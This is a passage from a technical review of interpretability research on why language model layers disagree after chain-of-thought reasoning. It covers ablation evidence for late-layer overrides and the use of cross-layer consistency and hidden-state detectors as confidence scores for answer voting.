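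The paper's appendix supports this. Xie and colleagues repeated the feed-forward analysis there with probes trained on the correct answers and got similar results. Llama's answers on PrOntoQA were right barely more often than chance, so the two sets of labels were almost unrelated. If probes trained on either set resemble late value vectors, the clustering probably has more to do with where the probes were trained than with how the model chooses its answer.

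Geva and colleagues give a further reason not to assume that activity in late layers decides the answer. On ordinary Wikipedia text, some of the most extreme changes to the top candidate's score came from vectors in the last layers that favour rare words. They suggest that these vectors leave the top prediction unchanged because it is often already final by then.

However, feed-forward layers may do more than write out a result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes neurons in later feed-forward layers that correspond to the current state of a problem and update with each step of the rationale. If such neurons are common, the later layers also do some of the reasoning.

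### Studies that trace the attention heads

*How to think step-by-step* analysed the most similar setting, Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA with worked examples. It broke each rationale into ten subtasks, such as choosing the next rule, copying its second half and combining two statements. To find the attention heads that matter, the researchers replaced the outputs of other heads with an average taken from different questions, because replacing them with zeros disrupted the model too much. Depending on the subtask, they could replace 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads and keep 88% to 100% of the correct predictions.

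Answer-writing heads appear only after layer 16, and two other results also pointed to a change near the middle of the model. A classifier was best at telling whether a rule linked two invented terms when it used the hidden states of layers 10 to 15. After layer 16, heads increasingly favoured words that followed from the context. The researchers used questions that the full model answered correctly to measure the effect of replacing heads, so the change in function near the middle is part of how the model succeeds.

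This agrees with Xie and colleagues about the order of events but not about what is wrong with it. It also shows a gap in their comparison, because they measured reading only in attention and writing only in feed-forward layers, while attention heads did both in *How to think step-by-step*. A complete comparison would include how much each layer's attention output pushes towards "True" or "False". *How to think step-by-step* has the opposite gap, because it uses invented terms to limit the role of the feed-forward layers and does not analyse those layers. Its last subtask, completing a sentence like "Max is" with "bright", comes one step before the final "True" or "False".

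In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) tested the order causally in four newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The models solved logic puzzles in a compact notation where every step names its premises and a rule. The researchers altered one fact or rule in a prompt so that the correct next step changed. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the original run into the altered one and measured how much this raised the probability of the original step.

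The test found different heads depending on where the output was copied. At the altered fact or rule, it found heads that read the information, and at the last position before the model wrote its choice, it found heads that use the information to decide. In all four models, the reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the deciding heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, heads in layers 11 and 12 passed information about a rule's conditions to a deciding head in layer 19. Part of this order is unavoidable, because information at an earlier position can affect the choice only if a later layer retrieves it.

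Nguyen and colleagues then switched off the most important heads of every type, about 3% of the total. The share of correct reasoning steps on their own puzzles fell almost to zero in every model, far lower than when they switched off random heads. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped to 44.6% on PrOntoQA and to 29.2% on a version of ProofWriter with three possible answers, which is no better than guessing. The models therefore need this sequence of reading and deciding in order to reason correctly. However, the experiments concern choices within the rationale and leave out the feed-forward layers.

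Zhang and colleagues also report that changing the activations of key reasoning tokens could flip the final answer, and that information seemed to travel from the reasoning to the answer in the middle layers. This supports the reading half of the explanation better than attention weights alone do, but it doesn't show that any of that information goes unused afterwards.

### What an ablation would have to show

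To show that late feed-forward layers discard correct information, researchers would have to weaken those layers and see answers improve. The clearest test cases are wrong answers where the middle layers favour the right one. If the late layers do discard correct information, weakening their value vectors at the answer token should correct many of these answers and change few that were already right. Weakening other vectors in the same layers, with similarly large coefficients, should have less effect. If the late layers only convert the answer into a word, weakening them should disrupt right and wrong answers alike.

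PrOntoQA would be a poor choice for this test, because at chance level even a harmful intervention can look harmless. If it reversed a random 20% of Llama's answers there, accuracy would go from 51.7% to

$$0.8\times51.7\%+0.2\times48.3\%=51.0\%.$$

The same damage would reduce Mistral-7B's accuracy on CoinFlip from 89.8% to 73.9%. CoinFlip would also allow a simpler check without ablation. If the layers that read and the layers that write are just as far apart on a task that the model nearly always gets right, the distance between them can't be what makes answers unreliable.

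Interpreting a loss of accuracy after an ablation requires careful controls, as a small experiment illustrates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied the outputs of attention heads from runs with a rationale into runs without one. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. Copying from a single head had little effect, but copying from a whole set of heads moved the output towards what the model produced after a rationale.

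When Dura and colleagues switched off one such set of heads, accuracy with a rationale fell from 65.6% to zero. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%, and switching off heads selected for their response to random inputs reduced it to 12.5%, a difference from the main set of only four problems out of 32. Switching off the main set also reduced accuracy on bare sums like "14 + 312 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%. Some failed answers omitted the phrase "The answer is" or included material from the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions besides reasoning. Late feed-forward layers could be just as necessary for producing a well-formed "True" or "False", in which case removing them would reveal little about whether they misuse a rationale.

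### Competing routes to the answer

Disagreement could also come from conflict between attention heads that draw their answers from different sources. *How to think step-by-step* found several such routes working in parallel, some using the question and others the rationale written so far. *Opening the Black Box* likewise describes a model that searches for a shortcut from the question while following the written steps, and the two approaches converge in later layers. If the routes produce different answers at different depths, the latent prediction can change between layers even though no computation was wasted.

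The two opposing rules about being amenable in the Polly question could cause such a conflict. Even after the sound rationale, an attention head that attends to mentions of being amenable in the question might pick up the wrong rule and make "True" more likely. Deleting the irrelevant rule about impuses while leaving the rationale unchanged would test this. The layers should then agree more often if competing routes cause the disagreement, but the deletion should make little difference if the cause is the distance between the layers that read and those that write.

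## Later layers that override an answer favoured earlier

A model overrides an answer when a middle layer favours it and later layers replace it with another. This can happen because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so later layers can outweigh earlier ones. A change in logit lens readings is not enough to show an override, because the middle-layer reading may be wrong. A probe that does worse on late layers than on middle ones is even weaker evidence, since the information may still be present but harder to extract. To establish an override, researchers have to show that the model returns to the earlier answer when they remove or change a late component.

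In the two main demonstrations, models answer directly, without written reasoning. They show at most that later layers can override an answer favoured earlier, not that this explains why layers disagree after a model has written out its reasoning.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models, including Llama-2-7B, text classification tasks from 14 datasets, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples. These had correct labels in one version and consistently swapped labels in another, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. The researchers read each layer's answer with the logit lens and the median threshold that Xie and colleagues later adopted.

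False labels made the models less accurate. With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false than when they were correct. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the label implied by the false examples about twice as often with 40 examples as it did at the start.

Accuracy in the early layers was similar for prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones, then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers. These lie between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B. After these layers, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with false ones. With false labels, Llama-2-7B's prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than its final prediction on all 14 datasets.

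The researchers then set the outputs of GPT-J's attention heads, its feed-forward layers or both to zero in all layers after the 16th. Average accuracy changed as follows, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Late components removed from GPT-J | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
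| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing both the late attention heads and the late feed-forward layers is the same calculation as applying the logit lens at layer 16, so the last row adds no causal evidence. Removing only the heads does provide such evidence, because it brought accuracy with false labels back to its level at layer 16 and lowered accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. This is as expected if late attention overrides the earlier answer, although the averages don't show whether the corrected answers were the ones that layer 16 had right. The effect was weaker in GPT-2 XL, where removing late heads raised accuracy with false labels from 42.0% to 46.1%, and absent in GPT-NeoX, where accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.4%.

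### False induction heads

To find out which heads were responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that copy labels from similar examples. In a toy dataset, the prompt might give "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" the label "sport". When the model has to classify "beet", a false induction head attends to "sport" after the other vegetables and makes that word more likely. With $K$ possible labels, and $\alpha_i$ as the weight that the head gives to the label of example $i$, the researchers scored each head by

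$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}}\alpha_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\alpha_i.$$

The researchers removed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. This closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and false labels across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. They had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the selection was not tuned to the other 14. The heads also directly raised the false label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of heads.

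The late layers' answers were wrong only if the labels keep their ordinary meaning. When all 40 examples swap "positive" and "negative", continuing the pattern is a reasonable reading of the task. The middle layers seem to rely on the ordinary meaning. When Halawi and colleagues used "A" and "B" as the labels in one sentiment dataset and again mislabelled the examples, stopping early did no better than chance. The effect also depended on the prompt format. On the same dataset, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for only 10 of 15 formats.

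### A faulty rationale as a false example

A faulty rationale could have a similar effect. If it wrongly concludes "Polly is amenable", a late head might attend to that conclusion and promote "True", even if middle layers had extracted "False" from the rules in the question. The layers would then disagree, and removing the head would restore "False".

Copying from false examples is harmful because the model can classify a film review without them, but the comparison is limited because a conclusion in a rationale is often the best information the model has. After the sound rationale, the same head would copy "not amenable" and help produce the correct answer. In PrOntoQA, where world knowledge doesn't help, removing such a head might break more answers than it repaired.

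Some evidence also goes against a simple version of this idea. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used the logit lens to compare cases where the written reasoning was faithful with cases where it was not. The answer's score across the layers looked the same in both, with an average difference of only 0.017 at the second-to-last layer. The researchers also took the direction that a probe associated with carrying an error forward and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states at nine layers, but the error rate stayed at 0.0%. In most of these examples the model had bypassed the error, so the result is weak evidence about answers that had gone wrong.

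### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that late layers suppress correct answers even when the prompt contains nothing false. They had models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families complete prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the answers 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Results were similar in larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and in versions trained to follow instructions.

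Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count, with accuracy above 80% in most layers at the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also probed the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and accuracy stayed below 80%. Some of the information is therefore already missing or harder to read at that position before the last layers could suppress it.

To find suppression, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each attention and feed-forward step in about 100 wrong answers per model. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one:

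$$\Delta_p=P(\text{model's answer})-P(\text{correct answer}).$$

In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's feed-forward part accounted for about 7.5 percentage points of suppression by this measure, and the same layer's attention for only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's feed-forward part accounted for 4 points, the last layer's attention for 9, and the last layer's feed-forward part for 8.

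These are lens readings, and the gap can widen even when the correct answer becomes more likely. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 30% and the correct "2" a probability of 20% before the last feed-forward layer. If the layer moves probability from other words to digits, the two might rise to 45% and 30%. The gap grows from 10 to 15 points, although the ratio between the two has not changed. Choosing only wrong answers also guarantees a positive gap at the end. A widening gap therefore does not establish an override, which would require the correct count to have been ahead at some earlier layer.

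### Patching the letter counts

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They paired a clean prompt with an altered one that had a different word, letter or both, for example by replacing "apple" with "ada" in a question about the letter a. They then copied activations from the clean run into the altered run. They computed the same recovery as Curth and colleagues, but without the floor at zero, and defined $\Delta$ as the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two strongest wrong ones. A negative recovery means that the activation from the clean run made the correct answer less likely. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a recovery of about −10% to −15%, which they interpret as support for suppression.

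This test doesn't show why the models fail, because the researchers kept only pairs where $\Delta$ was positive in the clean run. In those pairs, the model already favoured the correct count over the average of its main rivals. The head may slightly weaken correct answers in these cases without causing the wrong ones elsewhere. The method of averaging also exaggerates extreme values, because it weights each score by its own size. Nine scores of 0.01 and one of −0.10 have an ordinary average of −0.001, but a weighted average of

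$$\frac{9(0.01)^2-(0.10)^2}{9(0.01)+0.10}\approx-0.048.$$

### Suppression or a strong habit

Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost every question, which suggests a simpler explanation than the models working out the correct count and then discarding it. The late layers may favour "1" whatever the word is. They would then seem to suppress the correct answer when it is "2" or "3", but would favour it when it is "1".

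The probes do not rule this out. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising words. But they trained a separate classifier for each letter on labelled words, and each one may have learned to combine traces of spelling into a count that the model never computes. Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the possible counts, so a habit of answering "1" cannot explain its errors, but this also means that the late layers had no single wrong answer to promote.

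Removing the last feed-forward layer's contribution would help distinguish the explanations. If the layer only adds a fixed bias toward "1", removing its contribution should lower accuracy when the count is 1 and might raise it when the count is 2 or 3, without improving the model's ability to tell the counts apart. If the layer suppresses a count the model has already computed, accuracy should improve for all three counts.

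### Attention and feed-forward layers as causes

Halawi and colleagues' results suggest that late attention overrides the earlier answer, while those of Datta and colleagues point mainly to late feed-forward layers. This may be because the wrong answers come from different sources. A false label is in the prompt, and only attention can bring it to the position where the model answers. A general preference for "1" doesn't depend on particular text in the prompt and can come from the fixed weights of the feed-forward layers.

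If this is right, copying a faulty conclusion from a rationale should involve late attention, and a standing preference for "True" should involve feed-forward layers. Xie and colleagues' explanation is mainly about late feed-forward layers, but their component analysis changed nothing in the model, so it cannot show which of the two is responsible.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that feed-forward layers near the end of the model mostly acted by promoting the correct answer. The researchers had conjectured that these layers caused a late suppression of the incorrect answer, but patching them one at a time had only small effects on that answer, some in the opposite direction.

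Feed-forward layers can still cause errors. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) examined failures in which a model could recognise the right answer but generated a wrong one. In models that the researchers had damaged by pruning (removing some of the weights), silencing a feed-forward block repaired some of these failures. In four of six cases, 32 units in the block accounted for at least 87.5% of the repair. In the other two, 32 units accounted for only 5.6% and 34.3%, so the fault was not always concentrated in so few units.

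### Late layers that rescue an answer

Late layers can also replace a wrong answer with the right one. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, compared pairs of short texts that differ in a single feature, such as a negation, and have opposite correct answers. Taking the difference between the two texts cancels any word preference they share. Models often favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers before the late layers corrected it.

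Deng tested this by zeroing the contributions of the last 15% of layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on negation fell only from 98% to 95%. But among the third of items with the strongest wrong preference in the middle layers, 11.0% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the weakest. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The late layers therefore mattered most where the middle layers had most strongly favoured the wrong answer.

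An override can make an answer more reliable, but a change between layers does not by itself show whether it did. The size of the change can also be misleading. In Llama-3-8B, Deng's measure of preference for the wrong answer was 0.72 with the logit lens, but only 0.023 when Deng copied the middle-layer states into a neutral prompt to see which answer they produced.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

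To test whether overrides explain the disagreement after a rationale, researchers would have to extend the ablation of late feed-forward layers proposed above to late attention. They would remove each at the answer token, after both sound and faulty rationales, and count repaired and broken answers separately. On a true-or-false task, if removal only reversed answers at random, it would repair wrong answers and break right ones at the same rate. If the removed component had been harmfully overriding earlier answers, the rate of repair would be higher.

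Limiting the removal to the answer token matters because changes at earlier tokens can affect the rationale. In the experiment by Dura and colleagues, the model sometimes kept writing what looked like reasoning without reaching an answer.

Overall accuracy can hide how many answers a method repairs and how many it breaks. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, weakened a late layer whenever its change to the predicted probabilities ran against the previous layer's change. They blended the hidden states from before and after the layer, in a proportion meant to depend on how sharp the reversal was. With their best setting, the proportion is always very close to one half, so the method in effect halves the layer's contribution. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K from 54.89% to 55.42%, a net gain of about seven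 questions out of 1,319. That gain could come from seven repaired answers and none broken, or from 107 repaired and 100 broken.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* has a similar gap. Its intervention changed the answer's direction in the final token's hidden state at several depths. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 64 layers, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, in either direction, was 10% at layer 32, 25% at layer 48, 55% at layer 55 and 30% at layer 62. On competition mathematics, however, the share peaked at 40% halfway through the model. Each rate comes from only 20 questions.

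### The closest test so far

None of these studies has run the full experiment. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, came closest, with an intervention inside written solutions to mathematics problems. They looked at solutions in which the model had written a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but had otherwise calculated correctly. They replayed each solution up to the sign and removed the part of five late feed-forward layers' outputs that distinguishes minus from plus. They did the same for correct solutions, and compared the results with those for random sets of five layers. On determinants of 4×4 matrices, with problems they had not used to choose the layers, the written sign flipped this often:

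| Model | Faulty solutions | With random layers | Correct solutions | With random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 22 of 126 | 5.5 | 15 of 138 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11 of 142 | 4.0 | 16 of 122 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 2 of 150 | 3.4 | 1 of 149 | 2.6 |

In Gemma, the flip rate was 17% for faulty solutions and 11% for correct ones. In Mistral, the rates were 8% and 13%, so the intervention did proportionally more harm than good. Llama-3.3-70B had 41 flips in 192 faulty solutions, and Qwen-2.5-72B had 24 in 147, but the researchers did not run the matching test on new correct solutions.

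Agarwal and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention. They subtracted three times the original component at the chosen late layers, which reverses it and doubles its size. In Llama, this flipped 42 of 121 minus signs in faulty determinant solutions, and 33 of those flips were corrections. It also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs but none of 72 correct plus signs, which shows that the direction they changed represents "minus" whether or not minus is right.

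These late layers seem to make the first choice of sign rather than override an earlier one. In most solutions, right or wrong, the written sign gained its largest lead only in the last quarter of the network. In Qwen, however, some late layers conflicted. Two pushed towards minus even when the model correctly wrote plus, while a layer between them pushed towards plus.

The results also show why a failed ablation is hard to interpret. In Phi-4, the written sign's score led by a median of 17.8. When the researchers took the 15 feed-forward layers that contributed most and replaced their outputs with average values, the lead fell by only 1.34. Evidently, other layers can sustain an answer when researchers disable the layers that appear to produce it.

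Testing the override explanation requires cases where the reasoning supports one answer and its stated conclusion gives another. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) contains 500 arithmetic problems in which correct steps lead up to a wrong final statement. For Polly, one could change only the last sentence of the sound rationale to "Polly is amenable". If middle layers at the answer token still favour "False" and late heads copy "True" from that sentence, removing those heads should restore "False". Removing them after the unaltered rationale should leave "False" in place. If that answer changes too, the heads may simply be how the model carries its stated conclusions into its answers.

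## Agreement between layers as a measure of confidence

Internal consistency can be a useful confidence score even if nobody knows why the layers disagree, as long as it is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Xie and colleagues give rationales with higher scores more weight in a vote.

Their method starts in the same way as self-consistency. For each question, they sample 40 rationales and note the answer that each one ends in. They then score every rationale by the share of layers whose latent prediction matches its answer, add up the scores for "True" and for "False", and choose the answer with the larger sum:

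$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{40}\mathrm{IC}_i\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i=a\}.$$

Plain self-consistency is the same sum with every score set to 1. Suppose three of five rationales end in "True", with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58, and the other two end in "False", with scores of 0.90 and 0.88. Plain self-consistency chooses "True" by three votes to two, but the weighted sums are 1.73 for "True" and 1.78 for "False", so the weighted vote chooses "False".

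### How close the vote has to be

Weights like these can overturn only narrow majorities. If $m$ of $N$ rationales give the majority answer, with an average score of $a$, and the others have an average score of $b$, the minority wins when

$$(N-m)\,b>m\,a,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac{m}{N}<\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

In the example, the average score is 0.577 for the majority's rationales and 0.89 for the minority's, so the minority can win only if the majority has less than 61% of the votes. With 40 rationales, the minority needs at least 16. In the Polly question, "False" would need at least 18 votes, even if every "False" rationale had the highest score reported for it, 0.875, and every "True" rationale had the lowest reported for it, 0.656.

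Uninformative layers match the final answer about half the time, so few rationales should score far below 0.5, and one rationale will seldom count more than twice as much as another. Even if each minority rationale counted twice as much as each majority one, the minority answer would need at least 14 of the 40 votes to win.

Xie and colleagues don't say how they balance the final predictions in a vote, but balancing them may move the dividing line away from an even split. The weights would then matter for questions whose votes fall near that line.

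### What the weights added

The researchers compared their method with greedy decoding, which uses a single rationale, with plain voting, and with a vote based on the probability margin. The margin is the gap between the last layer's probabilities for its first and second choices at the answer token. They also repeated everything with least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits the question into simpler ones. To decide whether Alex is opaque, for instance, it first asks what properties a dumpus has and whether Alex is a dumpus. Mean accuracy over the four datasets, in per cent, was as follows:

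| Model and prompt | Greedy | Plain vote | Probability margin | Internal consistency | Learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary rationale | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary rationale | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary rationale | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, ordinary rationale | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
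| Llama-2-7B, least-to-most | 63.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, least-to-most | 73.5 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B, least-to-most | 74.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, least-to-most | 78.7 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

With ordinary rationales, weighting votes by internal consistency raises accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points over plain voting. The paper's headline improvements of 1.8% to 4.9% match the gains over greedy decoding, and much of those gains comes from voting itself. For Mistral-7B, plain voting accounts for 3.4 of the 4.9 points and the weights for the other 1.5.

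With least-to-most prompting, the weights add 0.1 to 1.2 points, and on three of the four models they do slightly worse than the probability margin. The margin doesn't require access to the middle layers, so there is little reason to read them here. Changing the prompt also helps far more than changing the weights. A plain vote over least-to-most answers beats a weighted vote over ordinary rationales by 2.3 to 8.5 points.

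The results for individual datasets support the method somewhat more strongly. With ordinary rationales, it beat plain voting in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset and tied in the other three. Two of the ties were Llama-2-7B's results on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, where the model was close to chance. With least-to-most prompting, the method did better than plain voting in ten combinations and worse in two. The advantage for ordinary rationales is therefore probably real, even though most of the individual gains are too small to be convincing. Mistral-7B's gain of 1.8 points on PrOntoQA, for example, amounts to nine more correct answers out of 500.

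Xie and colleagues say they averaged their results over ten random seeds. However, on the three datasets with 500 questions, all 48 accuracies for plain voting and for voting by internal consistency are multiples of 0.2%, so each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. This would almost never happen with averages over ten different sets of rationales. The ten runs may have reused the same 40 rationales per question, in which case averaging did not reduce the effect of chance variation in the rationales.

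### Learned layer weights

The last column of the table comes from a variant that gives each layer its own weight $w_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y^\ell=\hat y^L\}.$$

The researchers fitted the weights on 500 held-out examples per dataset, in 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Each layer has one weight, so Mistral-7B has only 32 to learn. The last layer always matches itself, so its weight adds the same amount to every rationale. A large weight on that layer makes the result more like a plain vote.

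Learning the weights raised mean accuracy by a further 0.5 to 1.4 points with ordinary rationales and by 1.2 to 2.4 points with least-to-most prompting. With learned weights, the method beat the probability margin on every model with both prompts. But the comparison favours the learned weights, because they were fitted to 500 labelled examples and the margin used none. A simple classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline, but the paper does not include one.

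On the other three datasets, weights learned on PrOntoQA gave accuracy within 0.2 points of that achieved with weights learned on the dataset itself. This is surprising, because the models did little better than guess on PrOntoQA, which should make it a poor place to learn which layers tend to produce right answers. Perhaps the weights mainly discount layers that are noisy on any question, such as the early ones. This is a guess, because Xie and colleagues do not print the weights. One test would be to ignore the first third of the layers, which should achieve much of the same gain without any labels if the guess is right.

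The researchers say they held out 500 questions for tuning, but the version of CoinFlip they used has only 500, and they don't explain which were left for testing. Any overlap between the two sets would have inflated the tuned result. But weights transferred from PrOntoQA did just as well on CoinFlip, so overlap is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Telling apart answers to the same question

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for weighting a vote among rationales for the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scores of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one would be perfectly calibrated. But all the rationales for any one question would then have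 the same weight, so weighting would not change the result of the vote.

The researchers tested nine models on four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. They took their weights from the model's own assessment of its work instead of from its layers. After each rationale, they prompted the model to rate its answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and used the probability it gave to "1" as a score, which they call P(True). They also tried the rating itself, a rating from 0 to 100, and the average probability of the tokens in the response. For each score they computed the expected calibration error, which groups $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

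$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

They also took every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and counted how often the right one had the higher score. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the results were:

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Pairs ranked correctly | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
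| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score improved the vote least, while scores that ranked a larger share of pairs correctly were more useful, without exception. P(True) reduced the number of rationales needed by nearly half, but with ten rationales it raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to 70.8%.

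Xie and colleagues pool all the questions in a dataset when they compare right and wrong answers, so their comparison does not show how well internal consistency ranks answers to the same question. If every rationale for an easy question scored 0.85 and every rationale for a hard one scored 0.65, right answers would have higher scores on average, but weighting the votes by score would never change the result. The gains over plain voting show that internal consistency can distinguish between rationales for the same question to some extent, and the 40 rationales per question would be enough to measure how well. The comparison between questions is the relevant one for deciding which answers a person should check.

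Taubenfeld and colleagues also exaggerate the differences between scores before the vote. They weight a rationale with score $c_i$ in proportion to $e^{c_i/T}$, where a smaller $T$ gives more weight to the most confident rationales. With P(True) as the score, ten weighted votes matched 14.8 plain votes without this step and 18.6 with it. Xie and colleagues used the raw internal consistency scores. If they had applied this weighting with $T=0.1$, a rationale scoring 0.90 would have counted about 25 times as much as one scoring 0.58, so a few rationales could have outvoted a large majority, whether or not their answer was correct. Choosing $T$ well requires some labelled questions, and Taubenfeld and colleagues set aside 10% of theirs for this.

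Internal consistency uses only the position where the model is about to answer, whereas other methods use the whole rationale. One version of DeepConf, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes it, averages a confidence score over all the tokens in the rationale. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) notes that DeepConf can also save computation by stopping the model partway through an unpromising rationale.

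### Penalising unstable middle layers

Disagreement between layers can also guide what a model writes, instead of weighting answers it has already given. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, built a decoder called CoCoA that steps in wherever the model has more than one plausible next token. It continues the text from each of these tokens for a short span and averages the span's hidden states at each layer. It then measures the cosine distance between neighbouring layers in the middle third of the model. If $D$ is the average distance and $p_S$ the probability of the span, the main version of the decoder chooses the span with the highest value of

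$$\log p_S\,(1+\alpha D).$$

Because $\log p_S$ is negative, a larger $D$ lowers the value. With $\alpha=1$, a span with a log probability of −1.0 and a distance of 0.3 gets −1.30. This is lower than the −1.21 for a slightly less probable span with a log probability of −1.1 and a distance of 0.1.

CoCoA needs no training, but it measures something different from internal consistency. The hidden states of two layers can be far apart and still give the same answer, and a tiny change in the state can switch the latent prediction from "True" to "False" if the two were nearly tied.

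TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored here by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.8% with greedy decoding and 50.2% with CoCoA. Choosing among spans without the penalty ($\alpha=0$) gave 42.2%, so the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. In a separate comparison, a penalty based on all layers gave 42.8%, while one based on the middle third gave 48.1%. But CoCoA lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 42.7% to 40.2%.

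Most of these tests involved short factual answers or summaries. On GSM8K, where the model has to reason in writing, Llama's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.8%, a gain of about 16 questions out of 1,319. Some of that gain may again come from choosing among spans rather than from the penalty.

### Detectors trained on hidden states

With enough answers labelled as correct or incorrect, researchers can instead train a detector to recognise the hidden states that accompany mistakes. These detectors often work better on middle layers than on the last one. This fits Xie and colleagues' premise that the middle layers contain information about reliability that is weaker or harder to extract at the output. But most of the evidence comes from short factual answers without written reasoning.

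In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a single layer whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B on the WebQuestions dataset, the best layer was around the 20th of 28, with an AUROC of 0.877, and predictions gradually got worse in later layers. For Llama-2-7B, the best layer was about the 14th of 32. The researchers suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to choose the next token.

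Their detector can work from the question alone, before the model writes anything. On trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.873 for Qwen2.5-7B using only the question, compared with 0.940 when it also used the answer. Much of what it detects is therefore whether the model is likely to know the answer. That is useful for deciding when to consult a stronger model, but it would not help a vote among the 40 rationales, because a score based only on the question is the same for all of them.

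*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer for detecting false answers was always an intermediate one, but its depth varied with the dataset and the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC on five question-answering datasets ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 depending on the rule used to choose the layer. The paper's own rule estimates the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, roughly the number of quantities needed to describe how they vary, and picks the first lasting peak. This rule needs no labels, although training the detector on the chosen layer does. It did about as well for Llama as choosing the layer by the detector's error on validation data, and slightly better for Mistral-7B (0.853 against 0.846).

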